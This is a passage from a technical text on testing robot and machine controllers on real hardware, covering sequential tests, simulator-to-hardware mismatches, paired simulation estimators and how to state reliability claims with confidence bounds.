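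Sequential tests let a tester stop early without invalidating the result. In STEP, a sequential test proposed by Snyder and colleagues, the tester sets the maximum number of runs and the permitted error in advance. A program then calculates which combinations of successes are lopsided enough to stop the test at each number of runs up to the maximum. It divides the permitted error equally among the steps, so the total chance of a false finding stays within 5% whenever the test ends.

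In the towel-folding test, one controller succeeded in 56% of its fifty runs and the other in 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 runs of each, depending on the maximum set in advance, saving more than half the runs. Smaller differences were harder to settle. In a test of placing a carrot on a plate, success rates of 68% and 76% after 100 runs each were inconclusive, as were rates of 59% and 68% in a second comparison. Snyder and colleagues estimate that settling such differences with confidence would require setting the maximum at about 500 runs per controller. They also stress that an undecided test does not show that two controllers are equally good.

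Other sequential tests set no maximum, so the tester can keep collecting runs indefinitely. When the number of runs is limited, these tests miss more small differences than tests with a maximum. For a single success rate, the tester can similarly use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true rate with 95% probability, no matter when the tester stops. Abuelsamen recommends a Wilson interval for a test with a fixed number of runs and a confidence sequence for one that stopped early.

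Scoring partial progress can save more runs. According to Abuelsamen's survey, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that a sequential test on graded scores needed about 45% fewer hardware runs, and that it took 18 runs to settle a difference that required 80 with pass-or-fail scores. The saving applies to comparisons of average progress. A claim about the success rate still needs pass-or-fail counts, because a controller that always completes nine tenths of the task has a high graded score but a success rate of zero.

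### What published tests report

Abuelsamen's survey covers 113 methods for controlling robot hands, but only 70 of the papers state how many runs a reported rate is based on. Of the 89 with experiments on a real robot, 19 never give the number. Without it, readers cannot calculate a confidence interval or tell whether "90%" means 9 of 10 or 450 of 500. Where papers state the number of runs per task or condition, the most common number is ten. With ten runs, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of 72%.

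Newer papers are slightly more likely to state the number of runs, but the numbers have hardly grown. The survey recommends many more runs, and nobody has yet carried out its full protocol. Comparing two controllers on three tasks would require 57 matched pairs per task, plus 100 runs on unfamiliar objects for each controller and task. That is 942 hardware runs, or about 16 hours at one minute per run.

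Toyota Research Institute shows that testing on this scale is possible, at least for a large organisation. For every task and condition, it ran each controller 50 times on hardware and usually 200 times in simulation. The hardware runs totalled about 1,800. It could detect many of the differences it found only because its samples were larger than usual. Its paper concludes that there is a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

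A smaller team can still make its fifty runs much more useful by publishing each run's result, training seed, machine and starting condition, along with the success criterion and the stopping rule. Readers can then compute the interval, check whether the failures cluster in one seed or one machine, and combine the runs with later ones.

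## Testing on the real system

A simulator fitted to measurements of a machine can still rank controllers incorrectly. On one of the throttle valves, and also in a robotics competition, the controller that did best in simulation did badly on hardware. Only hardware runs can reveal such an error, but they are slow, wear the machine and sometimes damage it. Testers therefore have to plan these runs carefully, and can sometimes use an imperfect simulator to learn more from each one.

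### Ten digital twins of a throttle valve

Martínez-Jiménez and colleagues tune a valve's controller by using pairs of short experiments to estimate the gradient, which is how the cost changes with the controller's two constants, K and α. On a linear plant the estimate is right on average. To find out how friction affects it, they built digital twins of ten valves with the same part number. An optimiser fitted eleven constants per valve, including separate friction levels for opening and closing. It used the valve's response to a random motor signal and, for nine of the valves, to one cycle of slow steps up and down.

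The twins matched the responses to the random signal with root-mean-square errors of 0.9 to 3.5 degrees. On later step cycles that were not used for fitting, the errors were 4.9 to 13.9 degrees. Most of this error came from the angles at which the valve stuck, which also changed from cycle to cycle on the real valves. One valve's closed position varied between 2 and 30 degrees, which a model with fixed constants cannot reproduce.

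The true gradient can also be calculated in simulation, so the researchers compared it with the estimate at 100 settings of K and α on each twin. In the lower-cost half of the settings, a small step along the estimate would have reduced the cost at 69% of settings on average, with a range of 54% to 80% across valves. A random direction would reduce it at 50%. The wrong directions clustered around the hand-tuned controller, where tuning starts. Removing friction from the twins raised the average to 93%. Nine twins reached 100%, and the exception was the twin of the valve with no record of slow steps. Removing the motor's limit instead made almost no difference.

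Friction has this effect because both experiments of an iteration have to start from the same state. When the valve is stuck, the controller's integral term can start the second experiment at a different value although the angle is the same. If d is that difference and c is the size of the second experiment, the error in the gradient is

(d/c) · b

where b depends on the valve, the gains and the first experiment. Textbooks on nonlinear plants recommend a small second experiment, but here that makes the error larger. Halving c reduced the share of correct directions from 69% to 60%. Making c five times as large drove the valve into its stops and gave 63%.

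The twins explained a real problem. Eight repetitions on valve A before and after a step along the estimated gradient gave costs that differed by only 0.4%, well within the noise, so tuning had stalled there as it did on the twins. But the twins were a poor guide to which controller to use. This table adds two more controllers to the earlier comparison on valve B, with standard deviations over six repetitions:

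| Controller | Error on valve B (degrees) | Error on its twin (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton, final | 6.71 ± 0.03 | 7.27 |
| Adam, best along the way | 6.72 ± 0.06 | 7.00 |
| Older PI controller | 7.14 ± 0.08 | 6.73 |
| Hand-tuned | 7.25 ± 0.03 | 12.57 |
| Adam, final | 7.46 ± 0.06 | 6.68 |

The final Adam controller is still first on the twin and last on the valve. If the hand-tuned controller is left out, the order on the twin is the exact reverse of the order on the valve. Apart from the tie at the top, the differences between controllers on the valve are larger than the spread between repetitions, so luck in the test runs is unlikely to explain them.

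The twin of valve A ranked the finished controllers correctly, but it was wrong about the effect of tuning and the run-to-run variation in cost. When Martínez-Jiménez and colleagues repeated the tuning on the twin, Adam made the controller worse, whereas on the real valve it produced the best one. On the twin, the cost varied between runs by 6% for a narrow sweep of angles and 16% for a wide one. The real figures were 19% and 6%, so an engineer who used the twin to choose between the sweeps would have picked the noisier one.

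### Reducing the variation between runs

The 19% variation on valve A came from friction, and the cost of a run had a correlation of −0.90 with the motor command under which the valve was resting before the run. Martínez-Jiménez and colleagues changed the first experiment to sweep from 15 to 65 degrees instead of 30 to 60, and moved the second to around 40 degrees, away from both mechanical stops. The variation fell to 6.3%. The number of repetitions needed for a given precision grows with the square of the variation, so the original design would have needed about nine times as many repetitions to be as precise.

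Although the wide sweep was better for measuring a controller, it made each tuning step much less reliable. The gradient estimated from a single iteration typically pointed 47 degrees away from the average direction, compared with within 7 degrees for the narrow sweep. The researchers still preferred the wide sweep, partly because it covered the range of angles in their validation test. On the twins, lowering the cost over the narrow range had not improved tracking across the wide range.

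They also kept that validation test separate from the tuning. During tuning on valve A, the measured cost fluctuated between 21 and 31 with no visible progress, while the validation error was repeatable to within 0.08 degrees. On valve B, stopping when the validation error began to rise would have left Adam near its best controller, which was as good as the Gauss–Newton one.

### Two units of the same type

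Valve B needed no such redesign, since its variation was below 6% with either sweep. The difference between the valves also explains why Adam worked better on valve A and Gauss–Newton on valve B. On valve A, the gradient with respect to K was mostly noise, and Adam found the weak trend in it by averaging over past iterations. On valve B, that gradient was small but consistent. Adam rescales the gradients so that both constants change at a similar rate, so it gave K as much weight as the more important constant and moved past the good region, whereas Gauss–Newton gave K less weight.

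Two valves are enough to show that units differ, but too few to show how often each pattern occurs. Martínez-Jiménez and colleagues list the small number of valves and tunings as a limitation.

Robot arms can differ even more. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, trained a neural network on 50 demonstrations of lifting a box onto a desk, all recorded on one Franka Research 3 arm. They then ran it 50 times on that arm and 50 times on another of the same model. One arm dated from 2022 and the other from 2024, but both used the same control software and gravity compensation settings. The network succeeded in 98% of runs on the arm used for the demonstrations and 18% on the other.

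A simpler test points to a difference between the arms as the cause. The researchers recorded the commands for one movement on the first arm and replayed them 50 times on each arm. The average position error was 6.3 mm on the original arm and 32.6 mm on the other. Replaying a recording involves no camera or network, so the arms themselves must respond differently to the same commands. In a second version, the network outputs the desired movement, and a small linear adapter converts it into commands. The adapter needs about a minute of random movements on each new arm and continues to adjust during use. This version succeeded in 84% of runs on the second arm.

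The original network was just as sensitive to changes on a single arm. When the box weighed 530 grams instead of 90, the network never succeeded, because the arm gripped the box but could not lift it. It also failed in all 20 runs when the arm's internal position gain was 1.5 times as high, and it succeeded in 25% of runs when the gain was halved. Fifty runs on the first arm with the light box would not have revealed this sensitivity. However, the figures come from one task and two arms, so they are weak evidence of how much arms of this model usually differ.

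### A robustness score and ten hardware runs

The second "AI Olympics with RealAIGym" competition, held in 2024, tested learned controllers both in simulation and on hardware. Each controller had to swing a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end, up from hanging and balance it upright. In the acrobot version the driving motor is at the elbow, between the rods, and in the pendubot version it is at the shoulder. Teams could apply a small torque at the other joint to cancel its friction.

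Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence*, describe the robustness score, which is the average of six success rates from simulation:

S = (c_model + c_velocity noise + c_torque noise + c_torque response + c_delay + c_disturbance) / 6

For c_model, the simulator changes each of the pendulum's constants in turn while the controller keeps the original values. The next four terms cover noise in the measured velocities, noise in the motor torque, imperfect motor response, and delayed measurements. Each of these problems has 21 levels of severity, and the term is the share of levels at which the swing-up succeeds. The last term is the success rate over 50 random profiles of torque disturbances.

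Four teams reached the final. Three of their methods, HistorySAC, AR-EAPO and EvolSAC, learn by trial and error in a simulator. The fourth, MC-PILCO, learns a statistical model of the machine from recorded data and optimises the controller on that model. Each controller had ten 10-second runs on the hardware, with random pushes from both motors. A run counted as a success if the pendulum was up at the end.

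| Method | Acrobot, robustness score | Acrobot, hardware successes | Pendubot, robustness score | Pendubot, hardware successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | 0.75 | 1 of 10 | 0.77 | 7 of 10 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.73 | 8 of 10 | 0.91 | 10 of 10 |
| EvolSAC | 0.69 | 0 of 10 | 0.79 | 2 of 10 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.24 | 10 of 10 | 0.61 | 10 of 10 |

MC-PILCO was the only method that never failed on the real acrobot, although it had by far the lowest score in simulation. The gap in simulation was large on almost every term of the score. According to DFKI's *acrobot simulation robustness leaderboard v2*, MC-PILCO succeeded with 9% of the altered constants and at one of the 21 delays, compared with 58% and 19 of 21 for HistorySAC.

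Simulation and hardware results agreed better on the pendubot. AR-EAPO had the best robustness score in simulation and the best score on hardware, where it succeeded in all ten runs. However, MC-PILCO, again last in simulation, also succeeded in all ten hardware runs and scored only 0.01 lower.

Two confounds weaken the comparison. The MC-PILCO team trained its hardware-phase controller on data from the real pendulum, so the winning controller was not the one that scored 0.24, and it had learned from effects that the organisers' simulator lacked. Its win is evidence for training on real data more than about the score. The EvolSAC team could not attend and did not adjust its controller to the pendulum on site, so its failures may be due to a lack of preparation.

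Neither problem affects the comparison between HistorySAC and AR-EAPO. Their robustness scores on the acrobot were practically equal, but HistorySAC succeeded in one of ten runs and AR-EAPO in eight. If both had the same true success rate, a difference this large in either direction would occur only about once in 180 such tests. HistorySAC did worse even though its team had fitted the simulator to motions of the real pendulum and trained on several of the fitted versions. MC-PILCO succeeded in all ten of its acrobot runs, but the difference between eight and ten successes is too small to show that it was more reliable than AR-EAPO.

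The scoring method may explain some of the mismatch. A controller that tolerates delays only slightly longer than the real one gets a low score for delay but performs no worse on the machine. The score also adds its six terms with equal weight, however likely each problem is, and the test never changes two constants at once.

The ranking changed again between simulation and the real system in the 2025 competition, where the score was the share of a 60-second run that the pendulum spent upright. DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Simulation Results* lists scores of 0.66 for AR-EAPO, 0.65 for the sampling-based planner VIMPPI, 0.63 for a model predictive controller and 0.31 for MC-PILCO. Model predictive control, which is not a learned method, repeatedly plans the next commands with a model and applies the first of them. DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Real System Results* lists average scores of 0.76 for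 the model predictive controller, 0.62 for AR-EAPO, 0.57 for MC-PILCO and 0.36 for VIMPPI. Any retuning between the two tests would account for part of the change.

### A controller that transferred

Simulation is sometimes a good guide to the real system. Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, trained a speed controller for a 23-ton construction machine entirely in simulation and ran it on the real loader without adjusting it. Their simulator was a neural network fitted to recordings of the machine on different types of ground, made over a long period so that soil conditions varied. When a simple controller drove both the loader and the model, the root-mean-square difference between their speeds was 0.19 m/s.

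In the first hardware test, the learned controller followed a smooth speed command that alternated between forward and reverse. Its delay was 1.3 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for a PID controller. The team then compared the learned controller with three PID controllers in a production cycle under working conditions.

| Controller | Speed error (m/s) | Variation in engine demand (lower is smoother) |
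|---|---|---|
| Learned in simulation | 0.511 | 0.111 |
| PID tuned for smoothness | 0.709 | 0.035 |
| PID tuned on the machine | 0.569 | 0.258 |
| PID tuned in the simulator | 0.592 | 0.710 |

The learned controller had the lowest error and was much smoother than the two PID controllers with similar error. The table gives only one production cycle per controller, so the 0.06 m/s difference in error between the learned controller and the PID controller tuned on the machine could be chance, but the difference in smoothness is less likely to be.

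Later tests of a second network, which steers the loader along a path, still revealed a new problem. Where the loader switched from reverse to forward on sloping ground, it ran slightly too fast and strayed 1.54 m from the path. The safety filter makes its predictions with a simpler model that assumes flat ground, and the researchers allow for the resulting error with a safety margin.

### A staged hardware test

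Before the first run, the tester writes down the success criterion, the conditions to cover, the number of runs and the stopping rule, and freezes the controller. DFKI's *Benchmarking Global Swing-Up Policies on CloudPendulum Hardware* (2026) gives a good example in its rules for the fourth edition of the pendulum competition. Teams developed their controllers on real pendulums from the start, without knowing the pendulums' constants. On the day of the final, they handed in their code at 4 pm, and a separate group evaluated it that evening. The disturbances were undisclosed, so the teams could not tune for them. Each controller ran four times on each of four pendulums, and its score was the average over the 16 runs.

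The organisers had planned to hold the final on pendulums with altered masses or lengths, but dropped the plan after seeing how much trouble the teams had in the qualifying round. Engineers validating a controller can also skip such tests, but then they can't claim that it works reliably on altered machines.

The first runs use restricted power and an emergency stop that does not depend on the learned controller. A separate program or circuit monitors position, speed and torque and takes over when one of them crosses a limit. The tester triggers this stop on purpose before relying on it. Cutting the power may be safe for a motor on a bench, but a drone in the air needs a simple backup controller to take over. The written criterion should also state that a run ending in an emergency stop counts as a failure.

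Restricting power changes the plant. In the one-state example with the limited motor, halving the motor's limit halves the range of starting errors from which any controller can recover. A failure may therefore come from the restriction, and successful runs do not test the fast movements at which rate limits take effect. Runs at restricted power are for finding gross faults, such as a reversed sign, and do not count towards the success rate unless the machine will run at that power in use.

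Some teams keep a restriction permanently, in which case the restricted machine is the one to test. *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming* (Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis, 2026) describes the winning entry of the 2026 competition, a model predictive controller. The rules allowed 0.15 newton-metres of torque and 40 radians per second, but the team limited the pendubot to 0.1 and 20 so that it would rarely break them.

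The tester next runs the controller at full power under nominal conditions, with a new random start for each run. There is little point in continuing if the controller fails here. Otherwise, the tester moves on to disturbances and deliberate changes. In their tests before the final, Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis ran each pendulum ten times undisturbed and ten times with random bursts of torque. The pendubot succeeded in all 20 runs. The acrobot succeeded in all ten undisturbed runs but in only seven of the disturbed ones, a success rate of 70% with a 95% interval of 40% to 89%.

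The tester should deliberately vary load, wear and temperature, including the extremes the machine will meet in use. Load is easy to change by adding weight, as with the box. For wear, the tester can fit a worn part or imitate one, as Yonezawa and colleagues did when they widened the gap in their powertrain from 5 to 7.5 mm. Temperature takes longer to change because a motor warms up and cools down slowly, and every run heats it a little.

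This makes a fully random order impractical, but the tester can group the runs into cold and warm blocks and randomise the order within each block. For example, five units, two loads and two temperatures, with three runs of each combination, make 60 runs in ten blocks of six. Each unit gets a cold block and a warm block on different days, and a coin toss decides which comes first. Each block has three runs per load, in random order. The tester measures the motor's temperature before every run and lets the motor cool between runs in a cold block. Without these steps, if the heavy load always came last, a failure caused by a hot motor could appear to be caused by the load.

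Repeating the nominal condition at the end of each day shows whether the machine has changed. If the tracking error under that condition is higher than it was in the morning, the machine was not in the same state for all the runs in between.

If all 15 runs with the heavy load and a cold motor succeed, they support a success rate of at least 82% for that combination, but only if runs on the same unit are independent. The results from the two robot arms show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

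The log contains every run, including aborted ones. Each entry gives the unit, the controller version, the starting condition, the load, the temperature, any disturbance, the recorded signals and the outcome. If the tester excludes a run, its entry stays in the log with the reason. A complete log lets an engineer repeat each hardware run in simulation from the same starting condition.

### Correcting simulated runs with real ones

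Pairs of matching real and simulated runs make it possible to use a simulator without trusting it. The tester draws n conditions at random from those the claim covers and runs the controller under each of them on the machine and in the simulator. The score Y is 1 if the real run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and Z is the same for the simulated run. The tester then simulates a further N conditions drawn in the same way, with scores Z′. The estimate of the real success rate is

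p̂ = (1/n) · Σ (Yᵢ − Zᵢ) + (1/N) · Σ Z′ⱼ

The first term is the simulator's average error on the pairs, and the second is the success rate in simulation. If the simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points, both terms contain those 10 points, and they cancel on average.

For example, suppose the controller succeeds in 40 of 50 real runs, 45 of the 50 matching simulated runs, and 860 of 1,000 further simulated runs. The estimated success rate on the real system is 0.86 + (0.80 − 0.90) = 0.76. This is lower than the 0.80 from the real runs alone because, based on the simulations, the 50 conditions appear to have been somewhat easier than average.

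As the pairs and the further simulations are independent, the variance is

Var(p̂) = Var(Y − Z)/n + Var(Z)/N

Simulated runs are easy to produce, so N can be large and the second term small. The first term depends on how well the simulator predicts individual real runs. Real runs alone would give a variance of Var(Y)/n, so the simulator can help only if Var(Y − Z) is smaller than Var(Y). For that, the simulator must tend to fail under the same conditions as the real system, even if its overall success rate is exactly right.

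Suppose the success rate is 80% both on the machine and in the simulator, and there are 50 pairs and 1,000 further simulations. Var(Y) is 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16, so the 50 real runs alone give a variance of 0.16/50 = 0.0032. If Y and Z agree in 90% of pairs, Y − Z is 0 in those pairs and 1 or −1 in the others, so its variance is 0.10. The combined estimate then has a variance of 0.10/50 + 0.16/1,000 = 0.00216, about the same as 74 real runs alone would give. If Y and Z agree in only 80% of pairs, the variance is 0.20/50 + 0.16/1,000 = 0.00416, which is higher than the 0.0032 from the real runs alone.

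An agreement of 80% sounds high, but two unrelated scores that are each 1 in 80% of cases already agree 68% of the time.

| Pairs that agree | Equivalent real runs, unweighted | Equivalent real runs, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 138 | 155 |
| 90% | 74 | 91 |
| 85% | 51 | 68 |
| 80% | 38 | 58 |
| 68% (chance) | 24 | 50 |

The last column multiplies every simulated score by a weight w between 0 and 1, so that a poor simulator counts for less. The best value is

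w = Cov(Y, Z) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(Z))

The best weight is 0.65 at 90% agreement, 0.36 at 80%, and zero if the simulator's results don't predict the real ones, in which case the estimate uses only the 50 real runs. The table assumes the tester already knows the best weight. In practice the tester has to estimate it from data, and with few pairs, an interval that treats the estimated weight as exact can be too narrow.

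The simulator helps least when the controller is very reliable. If the controller succeeds 98% of the time, the simulated and real scores must agree in more than 98% of pairs before the unweighted estimate is better than one from the real runs alone. A simulator in which every run succeeds would reach 98% agreement but add no information, because it never predicts a failure.

The simulator also has to stay fixed once the paired runs begin. If an engineer adjusts it until it reproduces the 50 real results, it will match those results more closely than it matches others, and the interval will be too narrow. Fifty pairs from one machine correct the simulator only for that machine, so supporting a claim about a product line requires pairs from several units.

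### The method on robot arms

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied this idea to a robot arm that picks up objects. Their method, SureSim, uses the estimate above, except that the paired simulations also count towards the simulated average. Its intervals are valid for any number of runs and any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, made a 3D model of each from a photograph and rebuilt the robot's workspace in a simulator. The additional simulations used up to 2,100 objects from an existing collection.

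The researchers tested two neural networks. One had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they tried it on all the other objects. The other was π₀, a general-purpose network for controlling robots, which they had trained further on seven objects. Runs could earn partial credit, for instance for grasping an object but not releasing it correctly. Each test used 60 pairs, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 random selections from their data.

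| Test | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Average real score | Variance of real score | Variance of real minus simulated score | Hardware runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato network | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato network, the simulator almost halved the variance, which by the simple formula would save up to 48% of the runs. The actual saving was smaller, probably because intervals that assume so little about the scores have to be wider. Adding 700 simulations reduced the average width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.160. Beyond a certain point, more simulations did not help because they could not reduce the error on the 60 pairs.

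In the third test, π₀ succeeded almost every time, and the simulator could not predict its rare failures. Many validations happen under these conditions, because a controller is usually validated only after it works well.

To get even a moderate correlation, the researchers used the same random seed for the network in both runs of each pair. They also averaged each simulated score over 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around the real one, because a tiny shift could turn a success into a failure. Repeated hardware runs from the same start can also end differently, which limits how well any simulator can predict them.

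Badithela and colleagues also tried control variates, a related method that chooses the weight from the observed correlation. To check how often the intervals contained the true value, they treated one simulator as the real world and another as its simulation. The control-variate intervals could miss the true value more often than they should, and adding simulations could make this worse. The SureSim intervals provably avoid this if the paired and additional conditions come from the same distribution.

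That condition is hard to meet with physical objects. In the test of π₀ with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on models of the real objects but 0.77 on the additional models, so the objects in the collection seem to have been somewhat harder. The average real score was 0.83, but the corrected estimate is about 0.78. The first figure is right for a claim about toy kitchen items like the 120 on the table, and the second for a claim about the wider collection. *Beyond Binary Success* uses the same kind of paired estimate for fine manipulation and avoids this mismatch by drawing all its conditions from one distribution and choosing at random which to run on hardware.

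## Stating a reliability claim and the evidence for it

A reliability claim consists of a success rate and a description of what the rate covers. Without that description, the rate means little, as with the two average scores for π₀.

### The parts of a claim

A complete claim has six parts:

- **Controller version:** the exact weights or gains, the software around them, and how many trainings the tests covered.
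- **Population of plants:** one unit, a batch or a whole product line, and how the testers chose the units.
- **Operating conditions:** the ranges of load, temperature, wear, starting state and disturbance.
- **Success criterion:** a measured quantity, a limit and a duration.
- **Rate:** the number of runs and failures, and the confidence bound they support.
- **Exclusions:** runs left out of the count, and conditions outside the claim.

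The criterion often takes the most work to specify. For an aircraft engine controller that must handle wear, VALU3S's *Robust operation under system parameter perturbation* lists three objectives: a smooth response to the pilot, steady running when the pilot changes nothing, and operation within critical limits. Each objective needs a number, such as the largest permitted fluctuation in engine speed, before anyone can score a run.

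The unit of the failure rate also matters. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that flight controls are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing. So a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour.

### Rewriting "robust and succeeded in all 50 tests"

Suppose a report on a throttle-valve controller states that "the controller is robust and succeeded in all 50 tests". The team trained the controller once and ran all the tests on one valve. A reviewer can turn the sentence into a supportable claim in six steps.

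1. Delete "robust". Every run used the same valve in the same condition, so the runs give no evidence about other plants.
2. Replace "the controller" with "controller 2.1, from a single training".
3. Replace "succeeded" with the criterion, for example "kept the root-mean-square tracking error below 8 degrees for 60 seconds".
4. Add the unit and the conditions: "on valve A, when new, at 20 to 25 °C, from random starting angles".
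5. Convert the count into a rate. With the binomial bound, fifty successes in fifty independent runs support a success rate of at least 94.2%.
6. List the exclusions.

The last step can change the number. Suppose the log contains 53 runs, and the tester left out three because the power supply cut out. If the supply was faulty, the tester can exclude those runs and say so. But if the controller overloaded the supply, they are failures, and 50 successes in 53 runs support a rate of only 86.0%. Assuming a faulty supply, the claim becomes:

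> We trained controller 2.1 once. It kept the tracking error below 8 degrees for 60 seconds in all 50 scored runs. These runs used valve A when new, at 20 to 25 °C, and started from random angles. If the runs were independent, the controller's success rate on this valve under these conditions is at least 94.2%, with 95% confidence. We excluded three other runs because of a faulty power supply. We did not test other valves, retrained controllers, worn valves or other temperatures.

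Now suppose the fifty successes come from ten valves, drawn at random from production, with five runs on each. The team can make a claim about production, but the 94.2% lower bound holds only if all valves behave alike. Without that assumption, the team has to treat each valve as one trial. All ten valves passed all five runs, so the team can say with 95% confidence that at least 74% of valves in production would do the same, since 0.05^(1/10) is 0.74. A valve can't be more likely to pass five runs than to pass one, so 74% is also a lower bound on the average success rate per run.

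This bound is not overly cautious. If 26% of valves always failed and the rest always worked, ten random valves would all work about 5% of the time. If earlier tests had shown a correlation of 0.1 between runs on the same valve, the fifty runs would be worth about 36 independent ones, and the bound would rise to roughly 92%. Without such tests, the claim is:

> We trained Controller 2.1 once and ran it five times on each of ten new valves, drawn at random from production, at 20 to 25 °C. It met the criterion in every run. With 95% confidence, its average success rate on new valves from this production, under these conditions, is at least 74%. We excluded no runs. We did not test retrained controllers, worn valves or other temperatures.

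### Matching the evidence to the claim

A team can call a controller "robust" if it specifies what the controller tolerates and has evidence for that claim. Different kinds of evidence support different claims. For example, an engineer who has computed the gain margin could write that "the linear model of the loop stays stable for gains from 0.5 to 3 times nominal".

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
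|---|---|---|
| Gain, phase and disk margins | How far the loop's gain and timing can change before it becomes unstable | Large movements, performance |
| Parameter sweep | Performance over stated ranges of the plant's constants | Plants between the samples, effects missing from the simulator |
| Stability proof | Stability for every plant in a stated set | Plants outside the set, faults in the implementation |
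| Hardware runs | A success rate for the tested version, units and conditions | Rare failures, anything the testers did not vary |
| Field records | A success rate in actual use, including rarer failures | Other versions, failures that nobody recorded |

A reviewer can find gaps in the evidence for a claim by checking each phrase of the claim against the test log. If a claim covers −20 to 60 °C and every logged temperature is between 20 and 25 °C, the runs do not support that part of the claim. The same check works for units, training seeds, loads and software versions.

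Other evidence can sometimes fill the gap, but only under an assumption. A simulation sweep might cover the missing temperatures if the simulator models hot grease correctly. Littlewood and Strigini account for such doubts conservatively by estimating the probability that the assumption holds and counting the system as failing whenever it doesn't. If the sweep indicates a 99.9% success rate and the engineers are 95% sure of the friction model, the combined figure is 0.95 · 0.999, or about 94.9%. A larger sweep would barely change that figure, but a few runs in a hot chamber could.

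### Failures too rare to test for

Some uses require failure rates far lower than fifty runs can show. Critical systems in airliners, for example, are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This requirement is reasonable. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even at that rate, a single critical system has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

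Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails at most once per billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, because the upper bound on the failure rate is then roughly 3 divided by the number of hours tested. A single unit would have to run for about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids this problem. They used a stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 units running at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one.

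Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the trend in reliability. They fitted this trend to six programs from an earlier experiment. Even if it continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program. A team that retrains its controller after every failure faces the same difficulty, and retraining can also introduce new failures.

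The other shortcut is to let three separately written programs vote. If each fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. But testing cannot establish that the programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two given programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. Where researchers could measure joint failures, these were more frequent than independence would predict, and much more frequent in an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs.

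Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another version is more likely to fail on it too. Networks trained with different seeds in the same simulator would probably have this problem too, since they are all trained with the same modelling errors.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure should give the next t hours a probability of

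t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of also being free of failures. After 1,000 hours, there is only an even chance of another 1,000. They also considered the developer's record. If n out of n earlier projects met their targets, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten projects. Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but in their view does not bring the rates required in aviation within reach.

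### Fleets and prior evidence

One way to accumulate enough test hours is to spread them over many units. Researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. Strigini (2021) converts this to 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 miles per hour. A large commercial fleet could cover the distance much faster, but only by carrying passengers before anyone has shown that it is safe. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this a cyclic dependency and proposes basing the deployment decision on a combination of validation, engineering rigour, feedback after deployment and safety culture.

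Another reply is to count what engineers knew before the test. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a full probability distribution for the failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs much less. The assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering target ε, and a floor below which the rate cannot lie. Many distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

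θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

for any p above ε. For very small rates and θ below 0.95, reaching 95% confidence takes about

n = ln(19 · (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

miles. Zhao and colleagues set p to the human rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles and ε to a hundredth of that. With θ = 0.9, the car needs 69 million miles without a fatality, a quarter of the RAND figure. With θ = 0.1, it needs 476 million.

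The same calculation works for ordinary test runs. If a team wants to show a success rate of 98% and is 80% sure beforehand that its controller meets a target of 99.9%, it needs 82 runs without a failure instead of 149. By the formula for a developer's record, three earlier controllers that met the same target would justify that 80%, provided the new project is similar to those earlier ones.

Critics can object that the conclusion depends heavily on θ, since at θ = 0.95 the car would need no test miles at all. The method also cannot support any rate below ε, however long the test. A single fatality during testing raises the mileage needed to support a rate of 4.12 per billion miles with θ = 0.9 from about 190 million to 3.9 billion. This is because, in the least favourable distribution, a car that meets its target almost never has a fatal crash, so one fatality is strong evidence that it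 missed the target.

### Separate safety mechanisms

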